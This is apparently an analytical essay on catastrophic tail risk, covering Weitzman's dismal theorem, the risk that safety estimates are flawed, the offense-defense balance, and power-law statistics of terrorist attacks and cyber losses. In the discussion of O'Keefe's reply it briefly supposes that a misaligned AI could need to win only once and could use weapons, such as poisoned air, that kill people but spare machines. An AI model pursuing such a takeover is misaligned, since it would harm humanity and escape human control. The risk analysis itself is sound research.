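Weitzman's paper keeps the expected value finite by setting a floor under consumption that depends on how much people value the survival of civilization. With the multiple of 100 from the two-worlds example, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and with 1,000 it is 0.1%. The theorem states that the expected value grows without limit as the value of survival rises. In practice, a cost-benefit analysis gives a finite answer that depends heavily on the value of survival, which nobody knows.

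Weitzman wrote the theorem with climate change in mind, but his list of other candidates includes pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems". New kinds of attack seem to fit the second assumption, since there is little data on them. Two leading arguments for giving ruin special weight, Weitzman's and the one from Taleb's group, lead to opposite conclusions about genetically modified crops. Weitzman considers a disaster from these crops much less likely than a climate disaster, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the wild types that survived are hard to displace. Deciding between the two arguments requires knowledge of biology.

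### Critics of the theorem

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, accepted that extremes matter but doubted that they matter infinitely. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of a rule about how close to a fault line people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might call for a distance of 100 meters. If planners then consider the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on, the distance may grow but eventually level off, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. In strong tail dominance, the case covered by the dismal theorem, the distance keeps growing and there is no best rule.

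Nordhaus objects first to the assumption that the value of consumption rises without limit. This assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in $10^{20}$ or far smaller. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be extremely expensive.

Another objection is that a heavy tail alone doesn't make the expected value infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, risk aversion must also be high compared with the tail exponent of economic collapses. Nordhaus looked at ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found exponents of 3.7 to 4.5, or 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, Nordhaus concluded that the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

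That margin looks too generous. The formula in Nordhaus's draft uses the density exponent, while the data give the exponent of the chance of exceedance, which is larger by one. If the formula and the data both use the tail exponent, the theorem needs a risk aversion of only 3, or about 2.4 for the worst collapses. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) puts the range for risk aversion in the economic literature at 1.5 to 4. The data also describe single countries, which could trade with neighbors and receive aid while they recovered, as a world in ruins could not.

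Pindyck argues that once the value of an extra unit of consumption has any upper limit, the infinity disappears, and a thin tail can even justify more spending than a heavy one. He compares two distributions of global warming, one exponential and one a power law, which both give roughly a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The exponential gives a 22% chance of at least 3°C, against 16% for the power law. If the value of an extra unit stops rising at any point below nearly 10°C, the exponential justifies more spending. Similarly, a heavy tail of attack damage doesn't by itself prove that a society should spend more on defense. The probability of reaching a ruinous loss matters more than the shape of the tail beyond it.

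Weitzman had already replied in the 2009 paper that an upper limit replaces infinity with a very large number whose size depends on where the analyst sets the limit. Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. That position seems reasonable. The critics are right that infinite values can't guide policy, but the choice of a finite value can decide the result, as Weitzman argues. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, likewise found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

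Ordinary expected loss can give extreme outcomes a lot of weight even when it is finite. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

### Tiny probabilities and the cost of precaution

If a bad enough outcome can outweigh any improbability, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking AI risk seriously, replies that the objection doesn't apply because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply holds only if those probabilities are sound. It would work for World B, where the chance of ruin within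 a century is one in ten, but not for an invented scenario with an assigned chance of one in a trillion.

The cost of precaution is a more practical limit. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, including biological terrorism and a highly contagious virus, and supposes that society would pay 10% of its income to prevent any one of them if it were the only threat. Preventing all 12 would take 120% of income. In World B, the same problem arises with a single threat, because valuing civilization at the multiple of 1,000 makes the expected loss $80 trillion a year, equal to the world's entire consumption. So even people who give ruin enormous weight have to ask how much each dollar reduces its probability. Nordhaus adds that if no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however bad they are.

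### The chance that the estimate is wrong

World A's zero risk of ruin has to come from some analysis, and the analysis may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the true probability of a catastrophe $X$ in terms of whether the argument $A$ behind the estimate is sound:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

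A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. A report might put this at one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error adds one in a million to the total risk. The total is then about a thousand times the published estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

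A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

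Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if planets were often destroyed. The corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. The paper argues that any upper bound on the risk must mostly reflect the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

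The same reasoning applies to layered defenses. In the earlier calculation, six independent layers that each fail 10% of the time reduced the chance of a leak in 1,000 attempts to 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance that all six share a flaw that lets an attacker through, the total chance of a leak rises to about 1.1%. The shared flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of that, so a seventh layer of the same kind would barely help.

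Doubts about the estimate don't justify banning everything. Ord and colleagues note that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the two risks cancel. A second, independent argument also reduces the chance that both arguments are wrong. Correcting for possible errors matters mainly when the published figure is very low. It could multiply an estimate of one in a billion by a thousand, but would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

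### What Tabarrok's data measure

The choice of measure also determines how much the historical record should reassure us. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues from that record that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance bears the burden of proof. The essay relies on four sets of observations, none of which measures the cost ratio directly.

| Evidence | What Tabarrok reports | What it tracks |
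|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks since the 1970s | Computing became ten million times cheaper, but attacks never came to threaten a large share of the online economy | Actual losses, a rough guide to expected loss |
| US military spending on cybersecurity, 1980 to 2020 | Growth of about 4% a year, in line with the growth of the online economy | The defender's costs, which are half of the cost ratio |
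| War deaths per person worldwide, 1400 to 2013 | Large swings but almost no long-run trend | Actual losses, with peaks that say something about exceedance probabilities |
| Biological attacks | Sequencing a genome became a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in the attacks' frequency or damage | The number of attacks and their actual losses |

This is evidence about typical and average harm, and it counts against the prediction that cheaper technology will automatically bring many successful attacks. But it contains almost no information about the chance of ruin. If the yearly risk had been 0.1% since 1400, as in World B, there would still be a 54% chance of reaching 2013 without a catastrophe. Counting only the years since 1945, when nuclear weapons first made destruction on that scale conceivable, the chance is 93%. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found applies here too,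 because nobody could draw this graph in a ruined world. The writer Gwern, commenting on the essay, adds that the record omits weapons that were feasible but never built, such as multi-gigaton nuclear bombs.

Tabarrok also suggests that the balance is stable because attackers usually have to defend themselves too, so a technology that favors either offense or defense helps everyone with one of their two tasks. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that this doesn't cover someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon and has nothing to defend. Tabarrok's later essay *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a better reason for optimism. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers it would lose. The more damage an attack could do, the more defenders can afford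 to spend on preventing it. This should also hold for ruinous attacks, provided that a countermeasure exists and defenders recognize the threat before the first successful attack.

Cullen O'Keefe's published reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, challenges the use of war deaths in four ways:

- Deaths don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can prolong a war and raise the toll, as they may have done in the First World War.
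- A temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later loses the upper hand, and a misaligned AI might need to win only once.
- An AI might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. Poisoned air, for instance, would kill people and leave machines unharmed.
- The worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide do not appear on the graph before 1600, but several occurred in each century afterward.

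Formal theory supports the first point. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that the welfare of states first falls and then rises as offense gains the advantage, so two very different balances could produce similar losses. The fourth point concerns the tail. O'Keefe argues that the maximum matters more than the median or the mean if a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills half. Vasco Grilo objected in a comment that the worst death rate rose between some centuries and fell between others, and that with such heavy-tailed data a few large wars can't establish a trend. O'Keefe wrote in May 2024 that Grilo's comment and related work had been a significant reason to move away from the fourth argument.

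A reader of the reply on the forum LessWrong suggested another explanation for the higher peaks. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. If that is right, wars have become more likely to happen together, which can raise the worst case without changing the average. Individual wars need not have become deadlier for the countries fighting them.

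Grilo's own estimate of the chance that war causes human extinction, based on combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, is about 6 in 100 trillion per year. Grilo warns that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Ord and colleagues use illustrative figures of a 1 in 1,000 chance that the method is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk if it is. Those figures raise the estimate to one in a million per year, which is about 16 million times Grilo's figure but still a thousandth of the risk in World B.

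## The record of terrorist attacks

Tabarrok's figures are mostly totals and averages, which are of little use for studying the tail. Terrorism data are more useful because databases list the death toll of each of thousands of attacks. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined 9,101 attacks between 1968 and mid-2006 that killed at least one person. The average toll was 4.35. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths in the record. Above 12 deaths, the tolls followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.38, or a tail exponent of 1.38.

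Clauset and colleagues concluded that the largest attacks follow the same pattern as the small ones. Most earlier research had tried to predict how often countries suffer attacks, and treated the worst ones as exceptions. When Clauset and colleagues applied a typical model of that kind to death tolls, the highest toll it predicted for any attack was below 10, so a planner who relied on it would have prepared only for the typical case.

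### How likely was September 11?

Clauset and Woodard asked how surprising an attack of that size was, given all the others. By then the database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 had killed ten or more people. Their method has six steps:

1. Remove the New York attack from the data, so that it can't influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the remaining attacks, putting each one back after drawing it. Some attacks then appear several times and others not at all, which imitates the luck involved in any historical record.
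3. Find the death toll above which a power law fits this sample best (or simply fix it at 10), and estimate the exponent from the attacks above it.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one of those attacks kills 2,749 people or more, using the leak formula.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is the estimate, and the spread gives its margin of error.
6. Do it all again with rival curves.

A single pass gives 32%. The calculation is almost the same as the one that gave 29% in the 1,000-attack model, but it uses 994 attacks and a threshold of 2,749 deaths instead of 3,000.

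| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting where it fits best | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential above 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal above 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

The main result of 11–35% is therefore the range of four central estimates, and the full uncertainty runs from 6% to 67%. The uncertainty is this wide mainly because the curves nearly match within the data but diverge beyond it. Without September 11, the largest attack is a set of coordinated truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people, so each curve has to extend to more than five times the largest death toll in the data. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, but the later one could not distinguish it from the power law. The estimate also depends on the death toll at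 which the fitted tail starts. In 15% of the samples, the power law fitted best from 4 or 5 deaths upward, which lowers the tail exponent to about 1.2. The Global Terrorism Database, a different list of attacks that defines terrorism more broadly, gives an estimate of 53%, with an interval of 12–85%.

All these figures are well above 1%, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would have called September 11 a statistical outlier. The journal published their paper with six short replies, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, in which several respondents disputed the conclusion that the attack was not an outlier. Schoenberg (2013) proposed a curve from earthquake research that follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially. September 11 might be an outlier under this curve, but Schoenberg did not fit it to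 the data.

Clauset and Woodard estimated a 37% chance that explosives alone would produce an attack of this size, but Mohler (2013) fit a separate power law to the 43 deadliest bombings and got about 4%. Among those bombings, which each killed more than about 80 people, frequency falls faster with size than Clauset and Woodard's power law predicts. Mohler chose the break at 80 by eye, and the statistical evidence for it is modest (p = 0.07). The underlying objection is a good one, though, because medium-sized attacks are so much more numerous that they largely determine the fit, while the question is about the largest.

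The margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated attacks for which they knew the true probability. The 90% intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time in four of the six setups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. The historical chance plausibly lay between a few percent and 50%, which is too high for a planner to ignore.

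### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on this scale between 2012 and 2021. It depended heavily on the assumed number of deadly attacks a year. The chance was 4–12% with 400 attacks, 19–46% with 2,000 (the level of 2007), and 64–94% with 10,000.

No such attack happened in that decade or in the four years after it. The lowest scenario didn't happen either. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, terrorists have killed at least 5,582 people every year since 2007, whereas 400 attacks of average deadliness would kill fewer than 2,000. Under the middle scenario, the probability of a decade without a second September 11 was 54–81%. The outcome is consistent with the forecast, but it would also be consistent with a much lower one.

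A lower threshold gives a slightly better test. On October 7, 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ranks this as the third-deadliest terrorist attack since 1970, with September 11 first. If the tail exponent is 1.4 and attacks continued at the 2007 rate, the power law predicts between four and five attacks with at least 1,200 deaths from 1968 to 2023, and 1.4 attacks with at least 2,749. The CSIS ranking implies three and one, respectively. These counts agree fairly well with the prediction, but a somewhat thinner tail would fit equally well, and CSIS left out attacks on military targets, ethnic cleansing and ordinary guerrilla fighting.

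October 7 could be counted as one attack or as many. The database used to estimate the 1.4 exponent counts each target in each city separately, so September 11 has three entries. Under the same rule, October 7, when more than 1,000 Hamas fighters crossed the border at nearly 30 points, would count as many smaller attacks. Splitting up coordinated operations this way makes the tail look thinner and understates the danger a country faces.

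The forecast also assumes that attacks are independent and that their distribution never changes. Mohler points out that attacks come in clusters lasting weeks or months, and Gill (2013) adds that terrorism has had distinct eras, such as the decline of home-grown groups in Western Europe. White (2013) gives an example of how poorly past rates can predict rare human acts. Assassins killed three American presidents between 1865 and 1901. Extrapolating from this in 1902 would have predicted about five more assassinations in the 20th century, but there was only one.

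### Fewer attacks and the size of the largest

The Global Terrorism Database series published by Our World in Data, *Terrorism deaths*, stops in 2021, so more recent figures have to come from elsewhere. The Institute for Economics & Peace, which uses a commercial database, counted 2,944 attacks in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024. Deaths fell by 28%, to 5,582, and the deadliest attack killed 120 people, compared with 237 the year before. In this case the typical and the extreme improved together. In 2023 they did not. The institute's figures for that year, as reported in AAP's *Terrorism gets worse as global conflicts drive risk of new wave*, show 22% fewer attacks and 22% more deaths. Even without October 7, deaths would have risen by 5%. (The levels depend on who is counting. The US State Department's database has 21,596 deaths for 2023, according to DSG's *2023 CRT & Annex Press Release*,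 against the institute's 8,352.)

A falling death toll can be misleading. In Burkina Faso, deaths from terrorism fell by 45% in 2025, but deaths per attack rose to 14.3. Attacks on soldiers and police fell from 40 to 34, while deaths in those attacks rose from 419 to 643. Civilian deaths fell by 84%, but this is hardly a success for defense, since the Institute for Economics & Peace attributes the region's decline partly to jihadists trying to win over the population of territory they have recently taken.

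Over a longer period, the shape of the distribution looks more stable. The number of deadly attacks in Clauset and Woodard's data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8%. Large attacks therefore became more common along with small ones. The 2007 paper had reported an increase only in small attacks, but it re-estimated the threshold for a large attack for every two-year period, and the threshold rose over time, which could have hidden an increase in large ones. If the same pattern holds in reverse, halving the number of attacks would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe, as in the row of the 1,000-attack model where the defense stops attacks at random. That is encouraging for optimists, although the pattern comes from an increase caused largely by wars, and a decline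 caused by better policing might look different.

These databases can't settle that, because they contain almost only attacks that took place. Gill notes that plotters cancel or change plans and that governments sometimes keep quiet about plots they have stopped. The record therefore doesn't show what share of plots were stopped or what it cost to stop them.

Data on foiled plots in Western countries fill a small part of the gap. From 2022 to 2025, security services foiled 97% of plots involving a minor, which tend to be badly planned, and 68% of plots involving only adults. This fits the pessimists' worry that defenses catch weak attackers more easily than capable ones. But people acting alone were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. If very large attacks usually need a team, the police are best at stopping the kind of plot that could become a very large attack. They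 lose that advantage where a group controls territory and can train a thousand fighters out of reach of its enemy's police.

### Differences by weapon, target and period

Tails differ considerably between types of attack. The table converts the 2007 paper's estimates into tail exponents. These cover total casualties (deaths plus injuries), so they are not directly comparable with the 1.4 for deaths.

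| Kind of attack | Attacks with casualties | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 19 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Other or unknown, including September 11 | 1,000 | 1.17 ± 0.09 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 ± 0.05 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 ± 0.07 |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| In rich countries (members of the OECD) | 1,244 | 1.02 ± 0.09 |
| In all other countries | 9,634 | 1.51 ± 0.07 |

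Rich countries suffered only 11% of the attacks, but theirs had a much heavier tail. At these exponents, an attack in a rich country was about ten times as likely as one elsewhere to exceed the starting point of its group's tail a hundredfold. Pessimists fear this combination of a good typical case and a bad tail, but the pattern doesn't prove that defense caused it. Rich countries may filter out small attacks, but terrorists may also save their most ambitious plans for prominent enemies, and eight countries accounted for 84% of the attacks in the rich group. The estimate also depends heavily on which attacks are fitted. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a September 11-sized attack in a rich country over the 40 years at 3% when they fitted the whole curve, and at 23% when they fitted only attacks with ten or more deaths.

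Comparing the periods before and after 2001 is even harder. In the 2007 paper, the tail exponent for deaths rose from around 1 to around 1.5 in the late 1990s, which looks like a thinner tail. But the database began to include most domestic attacks in 1998, and these tend to be smaller, so the change can't be attributed to the security measures introduced after September 11. The danger was still visible in the older data. Using only attacks before 1998, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48% chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 over the whole period.

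### The fission-fusion model

Neil Johnson and colleagues suggested that death tolls follow a power law because the sizes of terrorist cells do, as cells keep merging and falling apart. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, generalized this fission-fusion model. It starts with a large, constant pool of radicalized people. Any two cells can merge, with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible ties between their members. Occasionally a cell collapses into single individuals. Every cell is equally likely to attack, and the death toll is proportional to the cell's size.

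In the long run, the number of cells with $k$ members settles at

$$n_k \propto k^{-5/2}$$

In a pool of 10,000 people, 5,000 would be alone at any moment, about 65 cells would have ten or more members, and about two would have 100 or more. The resulting tail exponent for deaths is 1.5, close to the measured 1.4.

The exponent doesn't depend on how often cells collapse or why. Clauset and Wiegel infer that breaking up cells may not make attacks less severe in the long run, because the members join other cells. Shrinking the pool of members would help, since half as many people would form half as many cells of every size. They also recommend obstructing mergers, but their formula gives this less support. The general exponent is $a + 3/2$, where $a$ measures how strongly a cell's size increases its chance of merging and equals 1 in the main version of the model. Making all mergers rarer by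 the same factor doesn't change $a$, while making large cells less likely to merge lowers $a$ and so makes the tail heavier.

All of this assumes that new recruits immediately replace anyone who is arrested or killed. Nobody has the data on the inner workings of terrorist groups needed to check this, or to check that larger cells kill proportionally more people.

The 2007 paper offers another explanation that fits about as well but leads to different advice. In its model, longer planning makes an attack deadlier but gives the state more time to stop it. If each extra month of planning doubles the potential death toll and 38% of plots survive each month, the tail exponent is 1.4. If better detection cuts monthly survival to 25%, the exponent rises to 2 and the tail becomes much thinner. Disrupting plots therefore thins the tail in this model but leaves it unchanged in the other, and the death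 tolls alone aren't enough to tell which model is right.

### Extrapolating to biological and nuclear attacks

Nearly all the attacks in this record used bombs or guns, and none were nuclear. The 19 chemical and biological attacks in the 2007 paper caused about 5,200 casualties. The nerve gas attack in Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of them, a figure Clauset and colleagues regard as too high. An exponent of 0.5 based on such data means very little. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3% chance that a chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 would occur between 1968 and 2007, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%.

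Extending the main curve at the 2007 rate of attacks gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 60,000 that terrorists kill a million people in a single attack. That estimate is surely too high for guns and knives. Mohler observes that the same curve implies a 1% chance that the worst of the 994 large attacks would kill more than 37,000 people, and asks whether such weapons could do that. The million-death estimate could be far too low for a contagious pathogen, because an infection, unlike an explosion, can spread beyond the people near the attack, even after the attacker is dead.

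## The record of cyber losses

Malicious software can spread far beyond the place where an attack began, though most cyberattacks don't spread this way. Insurance claims give a fair idea of what these more typical attacks cost. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), produced with a data group founded by insurers, covers 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims that led to a payment, half involved losses above $83,000, one in ten above $920,000, and one in forty above $5 million. Verizon chose not to publish the average loss but says it runs to seven figures, which makes it at least 12 times the median.

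Typical and large losses have both grown since 2019. Consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same period, and the last column adjusts for this.

| Loss exceeded by | 2019 | 2024 | Growth | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of claims | $60,000 | $110,000 | 80% | 46% |
| The top 10% | $435,000 | $1.05 million | 141% | 96% |
| The top 2.5% | $2.44 million | $5.14 million | 111% | 71% |

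Large losses grew faster than the median, but the threshold for the top 2.5% grew more slowly than the threshold for the top 10%, so there is no sign here that the most extreme losses grew fastest. The 2024 figures are provisional because lawsuits over a breach can take years. Liability to outsiders fell from 11% of known losses in 2023 to 4% in 2024, probably because many cases were still open, so the largest losses of 2024 may turn out higher than the table shows.

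The gap between typical and extreme is much wider for software supply-chain incidents, in which malicious code or a crippling bug reaches customers through software that they depend on. These make up only 2% of claims. Their median loss is about $253,000, three times the median for all claims, while the top 2.5% exceed $100 million, 20 times the figure for all claims. (The $100 million figure rests on only about 15 claims.)

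### What the claims leave out

Even $100 million is too low, because the losses in these extreme cases reached the policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay, and the database records the limit instead of the full loss. A $400 million loss under a $100 million policy appears as $100 million. Only about 0.7% of all claims reached the limit, so the median is unaffected, but the effect on the tail is large because supply-chain incidents were the most likely to reach it.

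Large companies often stack several insurance policies in what insurers call a tower, with each policy starting to pay where the one below it stops. If a company has three policies of $10 million each and the top one belongs to an insurer outside the study, a $30 million loss appears in the study as $20 million. Verizon therefore describes its figures as minimums.

At the low end, the study leaves out the 31,502 claims with no recorded loss, usually because the damage was smaller than the deductible, the part the customer pays. Including them would lower the median. So the claims probably overstate the typical loss and understate the extreme one.

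Insurance claims data omit organizations without insurance, as well as damage to reputation and other costs that policies don't cover. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) cites an estimate that insurance covers less than a tenth of cyber losses.

### Does the average loss have a limit?

The loss exceeded by the top 2.5% of Verizon's claims is 5.4 times the loss exceeded by the top 10%. A power law with that slope has a tail exponent of about 0.8, which would make the mean infinite if the pattern continued forever. Two points can't establish that, and policy limits obscure losses further up the tail. Researchers who have fitted whole tails to other data disagree.

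*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reports a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. The sample contained 956 American incidents from 2000 to 2008, according to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021). With an exponent that low, doubling the period multiplies the expected total loss by about 2.7, because a longer period brings larger breaches as well as more of them.

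Maillart and Sornette explain the exponent by the sizes of organizations. Under Zipf's law, organizations ten times as large are about ten times as rare. The largest possible breach grows with an organization's size to the power 1.3, so an organization ten times as large can have a breach about 20 times as large. Combining the two relationships gives a tail exponent of 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is within the margin of error of their estimate.

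Later American data suggest a heavier tail. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) examined breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. For breaches by outside hackers, the exponent fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, while other kinds of breach showed no such trend. For the second half of 2018, the paper forecast a median of half a billion stolen records, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion.

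Eling and colleagues used three databases that include losses in money as well as in records, and concluded that cyber losses have an infinite mean "in most cases". Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found an exponent of 1.24, and therefore a finite mean, using complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. The table compares the estimates for deliberate attacks, with 95% intervals in parentheses where reported.

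| Source | Data | Loss measured in | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues | US hacks since 2014 | Records | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| Eling and colleagues | Breaches listed by a US privacy group | Records | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
| Maillart and Sornette | US breaches of all kinds, 2000–2008 | Identities | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Eling and colleagues | Advisen, a commercial database | Accounts | 0.82 (0.70–0.95) |
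| Eling and colleagues | Advisen | Dollars | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Eling and colleagues | SAS, a database of company losses above $100,000 | Dollars | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | French complaints, 2015–2019 | Euros | 1.24 (1.21–1.26) |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether losses are measured in records or in money. The exponents for records are all clearly below 1, while those for money are close to 1 or above it. The cost per record falls as breaches get larger. Wheatley and colleagues cite an average of about $150 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but only $1 to $5 for breaches of more than 50 million. According to one study they cite, the total cost of a breach grows with the number of records to the power 0.3, so a breach with ten times as many records costs only twice as much. Dividing the record exponent of 0.35 by 0.3 gives a dollar exponent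 of 1.17, which implies a finite mean. Another estimate, based only on moderate breaches, puts the power at 0.76, which would give a dollar exponent of 0.46 and an infinite mean. The number of records stolen does have a heavy tail, but how much of that tail carries over into money is uncertain.

The victims also differ, since most of the French complaints came from individuals. Fraud accounted for 87% of complaints above €500. Among the 60,985 complaints that reported a sum, the median was €522 and the largest was about €8 million. A fraudster can't take more than the victim has or can borrow, which limits the tail of losses from fraud against individuals but not from a worm in a company's network.

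Advisen lists more than 110,000 incidents, but only about 5% have a known cost, and the dollar estimate for malicious attacks rests on the 87 largest losses. The interval around that estimate includes 1, as does the interval from the SAS data, so the claim of an infinite mean is well supported for records but not for dollar losses. In the SAS data, losses from deliberate non-cyber harm to companies had an exponent of 1.05, and the margins of error are too wide to show that cyber losses are more extreme.

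The French result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the interval doesn't account for the choice of method. When Dacorogna and colleagues fitted the same losses with a different standard method, they got an exponent of about 1.02, with a range that extends just below 1. A third method gave 1.04 with a much wider range, and several others gave between 1.15 and 1.61. The loss that 1 complaint in 200 exceeds was 25 times the mean, but their preferred curve put it at only 13 times. Simple errors also matter a lot among the largest losses. A manual check of the top 1,100 found some recorded without the decimal point, so that €500.00 became €50,000.

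A finite mean is still the more likely interpretation of the French data. This helps insurers, who can't set a price without one, but we can infer little from it about a disaster that strikes thousands of companies at once, because the data don't include one.

Because losses must have some cap, the exact exponent matters more for planning than whether it is above or below 1. With an exponent of 0.9, about 1 in 500 losses in the tail is more than a thousand times as large as the smallest, compared with about 1 in 5,200 with an exponent of 1.24.

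### More attacks of the same severity

Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, while the distribution of losses per incident had not changed significantly. They had to correct for reporting delays to see this. In the Advisen database, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before it was entered. Without this correction, recent years always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did, and an apparent fall in attacks may only reflect incidents that have not yet been entered.

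The stable severity suggests that defenders have kept the typical loss under control. Losses in Verizon's claims did rise, but those claims come from insured companies and a later period. With a heavy tail, more attacks still mean a larger worst attack, even if no single attack becomes more dangerous. If the tail exponent is 0.9, ten times as many independent attacks make the largest one about 13 times as large.

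### From single victims to whole economies

These databases mostly list each victim separately. If a single flaw shuts down a thousand companies, insurers receive a thousand claims, many of them modest, and someone has to work out that they had a common cause. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) instead adds up the damage from each widespread event. It lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. It excludes attacks on a single company, however expensive.

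The 24 events cost about $356 billion in total. (A summary elsewhere in the paper adds up to $378 billion.) The median loss was about $5 billion and the mean was $14.8 billion. Two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for 41% of the total. The worst year was 2003, with more than $130 billion in losses, and 82% of the damage happened between 1998 and 2004.

These figures are weak, as Johansmeyer admits. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular lists of the worst computer viruses. Ten events have only one estimate or several identical ones, which may all come from the same original source. For the oldest event, the 1998 Chernobyl virus, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer read "several" as two, settled on $1 billion, and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

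Where estimates conflicted, he used common sense to drop outliers and chose the source that seemed most credible. The table shows how much the estimates for some of the best-known events depend on this choice.

| Event | Year | Range of estimates | Chosen estimate | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $7.7–15 billion | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $9–19.8 billion | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
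| SoBig | 2003 | $30–37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
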